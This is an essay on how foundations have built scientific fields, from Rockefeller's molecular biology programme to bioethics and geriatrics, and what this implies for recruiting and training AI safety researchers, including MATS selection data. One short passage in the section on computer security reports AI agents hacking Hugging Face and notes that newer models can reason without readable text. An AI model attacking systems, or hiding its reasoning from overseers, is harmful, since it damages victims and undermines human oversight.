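# Philanthropic field-building and its lessons for AI safety research and oversight talent

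## What foundations do when they build a field

Most foundation grants buy something specific, such as a vaccine trial or a legal campaign. Since the 1930s, some foundations have also tried to create new areas of expertise. The Rockefeller Foundation did this for molecular biology, and conservative foundations later did it for the economic analysis of law. A handful of funders are now attempting the same for AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and for the related work of inspecting and regulating the companies that develop AI.

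Some terms recur throughout the subject:

- A *field* is a group of people who work on shared questions and have their own jobs, training, journals or meetings, and standards of good work. Bioethics became one in the 1960s and 1970s, when philosophers and theologians began to study the ethics of medicine full-time.
- *Field-building* is spending meant to enlarge or strengthen a field as a whole, not to obtain one particular result. Paying for a bioethics research library is field-building; paying for advice on one hospital's transplant policy is not.
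- A *fellowship* is a fixed period of paid training or research, usually under a mentor, which people win by competition. A summer of supervised AI safety research on a stipend is an example.
- A *placement* is a fellowship that someone serves inside a host body while an outside organisation pays, as when a charity pays an engineer to spend a year in a senator's office.
- *Capture* happens when a field's questions or conclusions come to serve its funders or employers where these differ from its stated purpose. Auditors whose income comes from AI companies might stop looking for faults that would delay a product.
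- *Drift* happens when a field moves away from its stated purpose without anyone deciding that it should, often towards what is easy to publish or be hired for. Safety researchers would be drifting if, paper by paper, they gave up hard questions for whatever conferences accept most readily.

Capture and drift can both set in while a field is growing fast, so a rising headcount is weak evidence that field-building has worked.

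### The standard tools

Funders have used much the same tools for decades. Fellowships pay newcomers to spend months on the field's questions and give senior researchers a reason to teach them. Endowed professorships give the field a lasting presence, because a professor keeps the job after the grant ends and can take on doctoral students. Centres bring together enough specialists to share seminars, staff and a library. Conferences help scattered researchers find each other and learn whose work is good. Journals give them somewhere to publish, and journal referees decide what counts as competent work, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs a promotion. Government placements are supposed to give specialists a working knowledge of government, and to give government some staff who understand the subject.

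American bioethics acquired most of these within about ten years. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started what soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and its early recruits wrote two of the most influential documents in the field, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) estimates that philanthropists spent a total of $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

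### How often the tools work

Luke Muehlhauser wrote that survey for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now known as Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had begun to fund research on the risks of advanced AI and expected to apply the survey's lessons there first. Muehlhauser gathered candidate cases from the funder's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, from an almanac of American giving and from colleagues. He chose among them mostly by how closely they resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016 and whether helpful sources existed.

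Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories, but studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He looked more quickly at cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy, and warned that his impressions of these were "even more likely to be mistaken". He budgeted under ten hours for the conservative legal movement and relied on a single book, by the political scientist Steven Teles.

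Two general findings came out of this. First, funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and these often work. For an academic field, they include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres; for an advocacy movement, they include student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. Second, fields vary hugely in who pays for them, whether the main donors pursue their own strategy or wait for proposals, and how much of the growth comes from deliberate effort.

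Geriatrics, the medicine of old age, shows how much one determined donor can do to build a field. The John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other interests in the early 1980s and by 2012 had made 560 grants in the area, worth $451 million. Muehlhauser had little doubt that the American specialty would have grown much more slowly without it. Environmentalism relied more on the public. The share of Americans who told Gallup that air and water pollution needed more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations gave seed money to nearly every environmental organisation of the period, but they had almost nothing to do with most of the roughly 12,000 local events that made up the first Earth Day. Small donors later provided most of the largest groups' income.

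There is limited support for Muehlhauser's "often work", since he gave no success rate and most of the cases in his write-up are fields that grew. The exceptions are cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom with tiny machines). Advocates of both courted the press before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser suspected that this had stunted both fields, but allowed that perhaps neither idea was feasible. Philanthropists kept both going for decades anyway, so money can evidently sustain a field that most scientists reject, even if it doesn't make the field grow.

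### Which movements grow

A funder cannot predict from a list of tools which subjects they will work in. The sociologists Frickel and Gross proposed some predictors in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They treated new schools of thought as a kind of social movement, meaning an organised, temporary effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from colleagues. Each of their four propositions is specific enough that evidence could count against it.

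| Predictor | What Frickel and Gross proposed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High-status dissenters | A movement is more likely to emerge when eminent people object to the main direction of their discipline | Outsiders and juniors start movements just as often |
| Resources | A movement is more likely to succeed when its members can get funding, jobs and prestige | Poor movements do as well as rich ones |
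| Places to meet and recruit | The more settings a movement has for sustained contact with possible recruits, the better its chances | Movements with no foothold in departments or laboratories grow as fast as others |
| Persuasive framing | Success depends on presenting ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field | Movements that antagonise their neighbours win them over regardless |

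Eminence matters because dissent is risky. A professor with a secure post and a reputation can safely attack the mainstream, but a doctoral student usually cannot. A reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), list money and the chance to publish as the fundamental resources, and add that a movement's members must eventually win secure academic jobs for the movement to last. Foundations can supply much of this directly and can also pay for meeting places. They have less control over whether eminent people are dissatisfied, or over how a movement's members talk about people outside it.

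Cryonics and nanotechnology fit the prediction about framing well, but AI safety fits the prediction about status rather badly. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field largely to two bodies, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. People there wrote most of the early influential articles, yet only a minority of them had a background in technical AI research. This one case doesn't refute the prediction, which is only about what is likely, and an Oxford philosopher does have status, though not in computer science.

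Nobody had tested the propositions systematically when Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Scott Frickel, one of their originators, in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Muehlhauser introduced them as a starting point that looked promising on the cases examined so far. Frickel said that other scholars had mostly added to the theory instead of challenging it, and that more case studies would not settle the matter because a case study is designed to tell one story in detail. He wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries, and was still looking for a way to identify and code enough movements to make them. Any such test would also have to separate cause from effect, because jobs and prestige both help a movement succeed and result from its success.

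### Why the record misleads

Lessons from past fields have to come from histories, which lean towards success because a field that never formed has no journal, department or founder's papers. Choosing cases by the quality of their sources therefore builds in survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Participants also wrote a good part of the record. Muehlhauser's reading on bioethics included a history by the Hastings Center's first president and another by a co-author of the Belmont Report, and his sources on geriatrics included the Hartford Foundation's own annual report. This fits Frickel and Gross's view, as described in *R5*, that origin stories are one of the ways a movement makes itself look legitimate.

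Foundations also pay for histories of philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies that the funder commissioned from outside writers, on subjects such as the Affordable Care Act, same-sex marriage and the price of HIV drugs, and three more that it supported through a grant to the Urban Institute. The problem is the choice of subject. A study of philanthropy's part in a famous victory starts with a success and a donor, so the only open question is how much credit the donor should get. Vanity is probably not the cause, since most of the studies are about other people's money, and Open Philanthropy published its internal review of at least one.

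Funders' accounts of their own work need more caution. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive wrote that the organisation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. According to Campos and Schiff, a small group of private donors had already been supporting such work for well over a decade by 2015. Both statements could be fair, since the early field was tiny, but someone who read only the letter would think the field began when the funder arrived.

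A field's success also depends on causes that no funder controls. The historian Robert Baker, whose explanation of bioethics Muehlhauser found the most compelling, points out that Europe had the same unsettling medical technologies as the United States, but European medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. The American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so legislators and courts that needed experts turned to the new bioethicists. If Baker is right, the foundations' millions bought so much influence partly because doctors had not claimed that role themselves. Neoliberal economists were similarly lucky in the 1970s, when high inflation and stagnation discredited their rivals. AI safety has been lucky too. Campos and Schiff place its move from niche to mainstream after generative AI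 reached the public, which happened in late 2022 for reasons that had little to do with safety grants.

### The AI safety field today

Three organisations come up often in accounts of AI safety talent. Coefficient Giving, which took its present name in November 2025, is a very large funder of the field. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. It began as a side project of some Stanford students, received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, and has grown from a first cohort of five to several cohorts a year of around 100 each. The mentors in one MATS stream, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, are grantmakers at the funder. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, pays people with technical expertise to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. There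 are also many smaller programmes. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists fellowships, residencies and policy tracks for people outside the usual hiring routes. Most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

AI safety is still a small field. In 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. These estimates come from a list of about 120 organisations and educated guesses at each one's staff, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They exclude researchers who spend only part of their time on safety.

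Growth is harder to estimate than size. Curves fitted to the same list give about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. But the method uses each organisation's present headcount for every year since it was founded, which inflates the early totals and understates growth. Comparing the 2025 figure with a 2022 estimate of about 400 people gives roughly 40% a year, which is probably too high because the later list covers more organisations. The true rate may well lie between these estimates.

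The only newer figure covers frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate of their safety staff in March 2026. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety, or 3.4%. OpenAI accounted for around 200 of them and xAI for two or three. The total is not based on a common definition of safety work, and it cannot simply be added to the 1,100, which already includes some lab staff.

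Spending has risen much faster than any of these headcounts. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025 with a staff of 11, who make up a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. The team works to increase the number of capable people trying to prevent global catastrophes, now mostly ones that AI might cause. The rationale is that recruiting others multiplies one's own impact. MATS is among its biggest grantees. Grant sizes vary widely but average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to potential applicants.

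The funder's wider budget for technical AI safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In March 2026 the chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that by September the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion, and that it had committed $352 million in August alone. Much of that money pays for research and computing, not training. Even so, the August commitments were more than three-quarters of what the Hartford Foundation had spent on geriatrics in about thirty years, without adjusting for inflation. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI risk research in mid-2016, but they now resemble it much less, at least in scale.

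## Judging whether a subject is ready, and drawing people from established sciences

Money alone did little for cryonics or molecular nanotechnology. Before paying for fellowships, then, a funder needs a way to judge whether a subject can use more people, and must decide whether to recruit established scientists or beginners. The Rockefeller Foundation faced both problems in the early 1930s, when it set out to bring physics and chemistry into biology.

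### Warren Weaver's programme

Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Its budget of about $2 million a year was substantial but, as Weaver explained in a retrospective for the foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958), far too small to cover every science. Until then the Rockefeller boards had decided what to fund mainly by the quality of the scientist or university, and their grants to particular sciences had favoured the physical sciences over biology by nearly four to one. In 1933 the trustees agreed to choose the subject first and then look for the best people within it. They chose the use of physical and chemical methods on living matter, part of which Weaver named "molecular biology" in 1938.

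Weaver's case for biology depended on timing. Physicists had become good at problems with two or three variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. They could also handle systems with billions of independent parts, because the averages are predictable even when no single part is. Neither method works on a living cell, whose parts are too many to treat one at a time and too closely connected to average out. Weaver expected physics to keep advancing without special help, whereas biologists could now borrow powerful instruments from physicists and chemists. Dean Rusk, the foundation's president, added that biology had been getting less money and attention than its promise deserved. The reasons may look tidier in this 1958 account than they did at the time, but Weaver also quoted a memorandum from early 1933 that already made the central claim, that people understood and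 controlled inanimate nature much better than living things.

The officers sought out researchers as well as taking applications. Weaver taught himself enough biology to talk to researchers, and he and his staff travelled between laboratories and recorded their conversations in diaries. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, they used contacts that earlier Rockefeller boards had made in Europe and America, looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines, and persuaded them to take up biological problems. They could also approve grants quickly. In January 1934 Weaver noted a Chicago researcher's promise to "clean up the vitamin work" within a year if Rockefeller paid, and the foundation approved a grant there four weeks later.

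Some grants paired a physical scientist with a biologist. In the Netherlands, the physicist Leonard Ornstein, at Utrecht, joined the microbiologist Albert Kluyver, at Delft, in a project that Rockefeller supported until 1957. W. E. Tisdale, a Rockefeller officer, reported to Weaver in July 1935 that the biologists had at first been "very much lost" in Ornstein's laboratory and that the biology had confused the physicists. By then the two groups were getting on well. Kluyver said he had learned from Ornstein's habit of constantly checking his light sources, because biologists would normally have assumed that the light was steady. The foundation made similar grants to Niels Bohr and his colleagues in Copenhagen, to William Astbury's group at Leeds and, later, to John Randall's at King's College London.

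Biology gained instruments from physics as well as people. The ultracentrifuge spins a liquid up to a thousand times a second so that particles of different density separate. In 1936 the world had only two high-speed analytical models, one in Uppsala and a copy in London. Rockefeller paid the University of Wisconsin to build a third, and a year later gave Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia a modest grant to develop an electric drive. By 1958 manufacturers were producing machines that non-specialists could run, so a biologist could use the physics without recruiting a physicist.

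Weaver's programme appropriated $88.3 million between 1932 and the start of 1959. Nearly a third went to agriculture and $48.9 million went to biology proper, though Weaver warned that many of the classifications were arbitrary.

| Use of the biology money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General support for biology | $23.4 million | 48% |
| Branches of biology, such as genetics and physiology | $11.1 million | 23% |
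| Biology with chemistry | $10.7 million | 22% |
| Biology with physics | $3.3 million | 7% |
| Biology with mathematics | $0.5 million | 1% |

These totals overstate the cost of starting the field. The Archive Center dates the biology initiative to 1933–1951, and from about 1951 Weaver reduced project grants in the United States because government money had become plentiful. If its budget had stayed at $2 million a year, the division would have spent about $36 million in total over those eighteen years. Fellowships took 13.5% of the $88.3 million and supported about 1,400 people in the natural sciences and agriculture, most of whom trained outside their own countries.

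### Did the programme create the discipline?

The essay *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* gives the most striking figure in Weaver's favour. Of the 18 people who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, 15 had received Rockefeller money, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. The officers had evidently found these people long before they were famous. But the figure leaves out everyone Rockefeller supported who won nothing, and a foundation that funded most of the leading laboratories would have supported most of the winners anyway. Weaver himself thought honours proved little. He called each grant "an experiment without a control" and considered it foolish to try to measure what the money had achieved.

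Historians have still tried to judge it. Kohler (1976), in *The management of science*, gave much of the credit to skilful management by Weaver and his officers. Pnina Abir-Am disagreed in a 1982 reappraisal. She doubted that moving techniques from physics to biology had created the discipline, and argued that the physical scientists tended to dominate the biologists in the partnerships Rockefeller arranged. John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels, Robert Olby and Edward Yoxen took up the argument in the same journal in 1984, and Abir-Am answered them in "Beyond Deterministic Sociology and Apologetic History".

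The dispute is partly about how to define molecular biology, which was the subject of Fuerst's reply. If it means studying large biological molecules with physical instruments, Rockefeller was funding much of this work before the field had a name. But the instruments were only part of what was needed if the term means explaining how genes store and copy information. For their model of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray pictures from King's College London and on years of work by organic chemists and biochemists.

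The charge that physicists dominated is easier to check, and the Dutch project counts against it. Kluyver was an active partner throughout the early years, and a similar project at Chicago ran into trouble when it had no biologist.

The applicants whom Rockefeller turned down could provide better evidence on whether its grants drew scientists into biology. Weaver was right that no single grant has a control, but a large group of rejected applicants comes fairly close to one. If comparable scientists moved into biology just as soon without a grant, the officers were good at spotting a movement but did little to cause it. Publication dates would also help, because a chemist who was already working on proteins before the first Rockefeller visit did not need persuading, though the money may still have sped up the work.

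### Nanotechnology and cryonics

Weaver's officers offered scientists in neighbouring fields money and a problem to work on, while the advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics took their case to the public first and then approached such scientists with criticism.

Eric Drexler's version of nanotechnology relied on tiny machines called assemblers, which a small group has promoted since the mid-1980s. According to Muehlhauser, chemists were irritated that an idea without compelling scientific support was getting more attention than their own work, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, set up in the early 2000s, used the name nanotechnology but largely excluded Drexler and sidelined assemblers. It funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology.

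Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, went further in opposing cryonics. By one account, they publicly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They also passed over colleagues with cryonics connections for promotion in their professional societies, changed the bylaws to keep out new members with such connections, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They urged the California board that regulates funeral directors to investigate. Most of this comes from a cryonicist, as Muehlhauser points out, so the cryobiologists' side is missing. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people in roughly half a century.

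If nobody can revive a frozen person or build an assembler, more tactful advocates would not have produced a field. This explanation is hard to separate from exclusion, because scientists are more likely to exclude people whose claims they think are impossible. A cleaner test would need an idea that eventually proved sound after its early advocates had antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields, or an unsound idea with tactful advocates.

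The fate of the word "nanotechnology" suggests that a subject is readier when scientists can start on it with the methods they have. Chemists could already do publishable work on small structures, and the government was willing to pay for it, but they had no comparable first step toward Drexler's assembler. A funder who had asked in 1990 what a good chemist could finish in three years might have seen the difference, regardless of what chemists thought of Drexler.

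### The price of changing direction

Even a ready subject may struggle to attract people who already work on something else. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much it costs to move them, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH pays for most of its research through open competitions, but sometimes sets money aside for a topic it chooses and requests applications. The data covered 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*. Myers measured how close each scientist already was to a topic by comparing the terms in their published abstracts with those in the request. He then estimated how the chance of applying changed with closeness and with the money on offer, taking into account that scientists also consider how many rivals will apply. Together,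 these estimates show how much extra money it takes to make up for a topic being further from a scientist's own work.

Getting scientists to change topics takes a lot of money. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation required a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers called a move of that size "qualitatively small". The published article's abstract describes the amount only as substantial, so the $1 million is best read as a rough magnitude. Closeness to the topic mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, so a scientist who is closer to a topic than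 four-fifths of their colleagues can still barely respond to the offer.

Targeted money can still be worthwhile. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost. It is less clear whether the grants change what people work on for long. According to Mancuso and Broström's summary of Myers's results in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), winners at first published work close to the requested topic but moved away again within a few years.

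Mancuso and Broström's own results are more awkward for funders. They studied 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, and measured how similar each scientist's papers were to the text of the call before and after the call. They compared winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster than unsuccessful applicants. Differences in how much people published did not explain this.

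Writing a proposal may itself change people, by giving them ideas and collaborators that they keep after a rejection. Or applicants may already be turning towards the topic, and the call only identifies them. Either way, the grant itself did little to redirect the average winner. However, some of the losers may have found money elsewhere, and a topic with no other funders might depend much more on who wins.

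This evidence tends to favour recruiting beginners over retraining established scientists. A student has no research programme to abandon, and an extra $1 million a year is more than three times the average grant from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. But Myers did not study students, and the lack of any shift in the Swedish data was especially marked among junior winners, who were already researchers with their own topics. The saving probably comes from reaching people before they specialise, so youth alone may not be enough. NIH grants also pay for biomedical laboratories, so a mathematician who needs none might cost much less to move.

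Beginners need supervisors, too, and in a new subject the first supervisors have to come from other fields. It can make sense to spend a lot to recruit a few of them. Weaver's officers kept costs down by approaching scientists whose work was already close to the new subject. Linus Pauling could study chemical bonds in biological molecules and remain a chemist, and Ornstein could contribute to biology from a physics laboratory.

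### AI safety and its neighbours

Machine learning is to AI safety roughly what chemistry was to molecular biology. Its researchers already have most of the technical skills, and many of the experiments use the same models and code. The two fields also get along much better than cryobiologists and cryonicists, since the frontier labs employ several hundred safety staff. But some people in AI safety think that companies should not build the most powerful systems until the science is better. Tact can't remove the friction this causes, because keeping quiet about the view would mislead recruits from machine learning.

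Hiring people by contract is one way to avoid asking them to change careers. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for machine learning researchers in consulting firms in *How much technical talent is there?*, a study funded by Coefficient Giving. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They used keyword filters and language models to classify LinkedIn profiles, and estimated that about 1,121 of these employees were capable of technical research, roughly the size of the whole AI safety field in 2025.

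The 80% confidence interval runs from 252 to 3,165, and even that may be too narrow. When the team tested its method on CVs that human reviewers had rated, it wrongly accepted about 7% of the unsuitable ones. At that rate it would wrongly accept some 240,000 of the 3.27 million employees, so the final estimate relies heavily on statistical corrections and assumptions about how rare such researchers are. The same method gave a figure of 9 machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which the team called implausibly low. The estimate is more useful as a guide to where to look for talent. Four-fifths of it was in 81 firms, and suitable people made up a far larger share of staff at small firms than at very large ones.

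Schons and colleagues also tested some firms. They approached 97, more than half of them from outside the list of 403, and invited eight to a three-day trial in July and August 2025. The firms had to implement a method for making a language model forget selected information in stages, and add it to an existing set of tests. Three firms scored over 90% and were recommended, two were recommended conditionally, and three failed. Every AI agent that tried the task also failed, but the agents ran on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which much stronger models have since replaced. A funder in December 2026 would therefore need to repeat the comparison before paying consultants for such work.

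The trial shows that some firms can carry out a well-specified safety task, but it is much weaker evidence that they could choose one. Even highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcomes and direct the research. Contracts can therefore add workers quickly, but they take up the time of experienced people, who are scarce in the field. Consultants who do good work may also move on to their next client.

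Mathematicians are further from AI safety, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) tries to interest them in its problems. The paper is arranged by branch of mathematics, so that a logician or a probabilist can turn straight to familiar material, and each section ends with at least one open problem that requires no experience of AI safety. The logic section concerns programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. A real program can only search for proofs up to some maximum length, so Levine asks how long that maximum needs to be.

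A logician could start on this problem right away. In Myers's terms, it is close to the logician's earlier work, so it should take little money to attract one. The danger is that the logician never gets any closer to AI. A bound on the length of proofs would be a respectable theorem even if nobody used it to make AI agents safer, so someone who understands both subjects has to keep checking the connection. Levine's invitation dates only from September 2026, so it is too soon to judge it by results. The number of mathematicians who publish on a second problem would be a better measure than the number who try a first.

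Computer security offers a more practical route into AI safety. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents reasoning in readable text about how to carry out the attack. Levine notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without producing such text. People who investigate break-ins therefore have their own reasons to care whether AI systems remain understandable, and moving into AI safety may feel less like a change of career for them than it would for a mathematician.

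### Signs that a subject is ready

Readiness is easy to see afterwards. A funder deciding in advance can at least look for the following:

- Competent outsiders can start on a real problem with the skills they have. When Rockefeller began a rice biotechnology programme in 1984, nobody had a DNA map of rice or any evidence that it would accept new genes, but molecular biologists had methods worth trying. The foundation talked some reluctant, well-qualified laboratories into it. Researchers had a map by 1988 and the first genetically altered rice by 1990.
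- Some people are already crossing over. Weaver's officers could find such people by visiting laboratories, and Myers's results suggest that they are the only ones who respond strongly to money.
- Experts next door accept the small results, even if they doubt the large claims. AI safety does well here, because a machine learning researcher can check an experiment on a model without agreeing about the risk of catastrophe.
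- Enough experienced people are free to set problems and supervise. This limits a field's *absorptive capacity*, the number of newcomers it can supervise and employ in a given period. It is probably AI safety's weakest point, if the consultants' need for outside direction is typical.

A promising subject can also make little progress because the funder is not committed. In the 1930s, Weaver thought important advances in meteorology were within reach and made some modest grants, but he could not persuade the trustees to adopt even a minor programme. He later called the effort "much less successful" than the foundation's support for applied mathematics.

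If a subject passes these checks on paper, a funder can test it cheaply with a small call for proposals in one neighbouring discipline. The funder would learn from the applications who is willing to move and how far their past work is from the topic. If it then follows both the applicants it funds and those it rejects, it will have the comparison that is missing from the debate over Weaver.

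## Choosing fellows and training them

After finding a promising subject, a funder must decide whom to train, for how long and under whose supervision. The larger AI safety programmes now make these decisions for thousands of applicants a year. The Rockefeller Foundation made similar decisions for half a century, and one of its directors explained its reasoning with unusual frankness.

### The Rockefeller fellowships

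In 1919, the Rockefeller Foundation's trustees felt that neither they nor their officers knew enough science to judge research proposals, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*. They paid the National Research Council to choose the foundation's first science fellows because the council's board included professors, people from industry and government representatives. The council had $500,000 to spend over five years on people who had already shown "a high order of ability in research", Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *National Research Fellowships in Physics and Chemistry* (1919) reported. It awarded 13 fellowships in the first year, six in physics and seven in chemistry, and the scheme supported more than 1,000 people over thirty years. By then it had expanded to fields including mathematics, geology, botany and zoology, according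 to the National Research Council's *National Research Fellowships*.

By 1946 the officers were choosing people themselves. Weaver expected to hire new staff after the war and wrote them a booklet of advice, which *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* (Barany, 2018) describes in detail. Officers had scientific training but were generally not experts in the fields they funded, so Weaver wanted them to know the scientists. He compared relying on other people's recommendations to "buying out of a catalogue". When officers visited laboratories, he preferred "sitting on stools and smoking with them" to formal interviews, and he encouraged officers to see scientists at home too.

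Weaver told officers to mention a committee that did not exist when dealing with applicants, so that nobody would realise how much depended on one officer's opinion. He also told them never to explain a rejection. Officers judged character as well as intellect because they wanted people who would lead their fields long after their funding ended.

Many fellows studied abroad, and the foundation generally expected them to have a post waiting at home, so the training led straight to a job. This practice also favoured candidates whose universities already valued them, and it would have been hard to apply in a subject no university yet taught.

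*Rockefeller fellows as heralds of globalization* (Tournès and Lin, 2024) describes a database built from the fellowship programme's surviving record cards. It covers 14,650 awards to 13,633 people between 1914 and 1968. The fellows came from or went to 134 countries and territories. Most of the subjects on the cards are in medicine, nursing, agriculture and public health, according to Empire ADC's *Fellowship recorder cards, 1917-1970s*. The roughly 1,400 people Weaver's programme supported would be only about a tenth of the total. So most of the foundation's experience was with established professions, where a post at home was probably much easier to arrange than in molecular biology.

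### Early or late in a career

The fellows of 1919 had to prove themselves in research before they were chosen. AI safety fellowships often require less. MATS, for example, takes promising undergraduates as well as doctoral students and senior engineers. Beginners cost less to recruit, but they need more of a mentor's time, and most of them won't be able to supervise anyone else for years.

Experienced people could become supervisors much sooner, but few will leave a permanent job for twelve weeks on a stipend. MATS now has a separate Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes one of its tracks, which is for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety. Larkin reports that residents earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year. A year's pay in the middle of that range would cover the stipends of eleven ordinary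 MATS fellows. The resident might still be the better investment in a field short of mentors, but only if they go on to supervise people.

### Who selects

A foundation officer like Weaver can act quickly and compare people across many laboratories, but nobody checks the officer's decisions for mistakes. A board of scientists knows more about the research, though in a new field most of its members will have built their reputations in older fields. Mentors have the best reason to choose carefully, since they have to work with the people they pick. At MATS, mentors used to do the first reading of applications as well as make the final choice.

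Having each mentor select fellows separately wastes effort when the same people apply to many mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who could apply to any of 40 mentors, was invited to interview with 12, received offers from five and then went elsewhere. The applicant later learned that these numbers were unusual, but every such case takes up the time of mentors, who are scarce in the field.

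MATS has since moved the early stages to a central review. The fullest account is an unsigned website, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which appears to draw on the programme's internal records. MATS's own pages for applicants support the website's outline but don't include its counts or scoring formula. MATS puts its acceptance rate at about 4–7%, and its Winter 2027 admissions also start with central evaluations and end with mentors ranking the remaining applicants. The website's commentary needs more caution than its counts. For example, the commentary credits applicants to the Compute Infrastructure track with higher pass rates at most stages, but the website's figures put them below applicants to the much larger Empirical track at every stage.

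The number of applicants may explain the change. It rose from 878 to about 2,200 in three cohorts, according to the site's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. The cohort of summer 2026 was the first with a fully central review, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for it:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
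| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The organisers planned for about 600 people to reach the mentors and about 120 to get offers, which would have been 5.5% of 2,200 applicants and one in five of those the mentors saw. Instead, 804 reached the mentors, so the chance of an offer at that stage was closer to one in six. Some of the extra people got through by other routes despite scores that were too low, including 118 whom the organisers added to top up the pool. Mentors ranked only 11% of those 118.

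### What the score rewards

Language models graded the applications against written criteria. For the Empirical track, which covers experimental research on AI models, the overall score was:

*Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

*Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics*

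The relevance score is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the research they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that applicants to the policy tracks got marks for analytical communication instead of technical execution.

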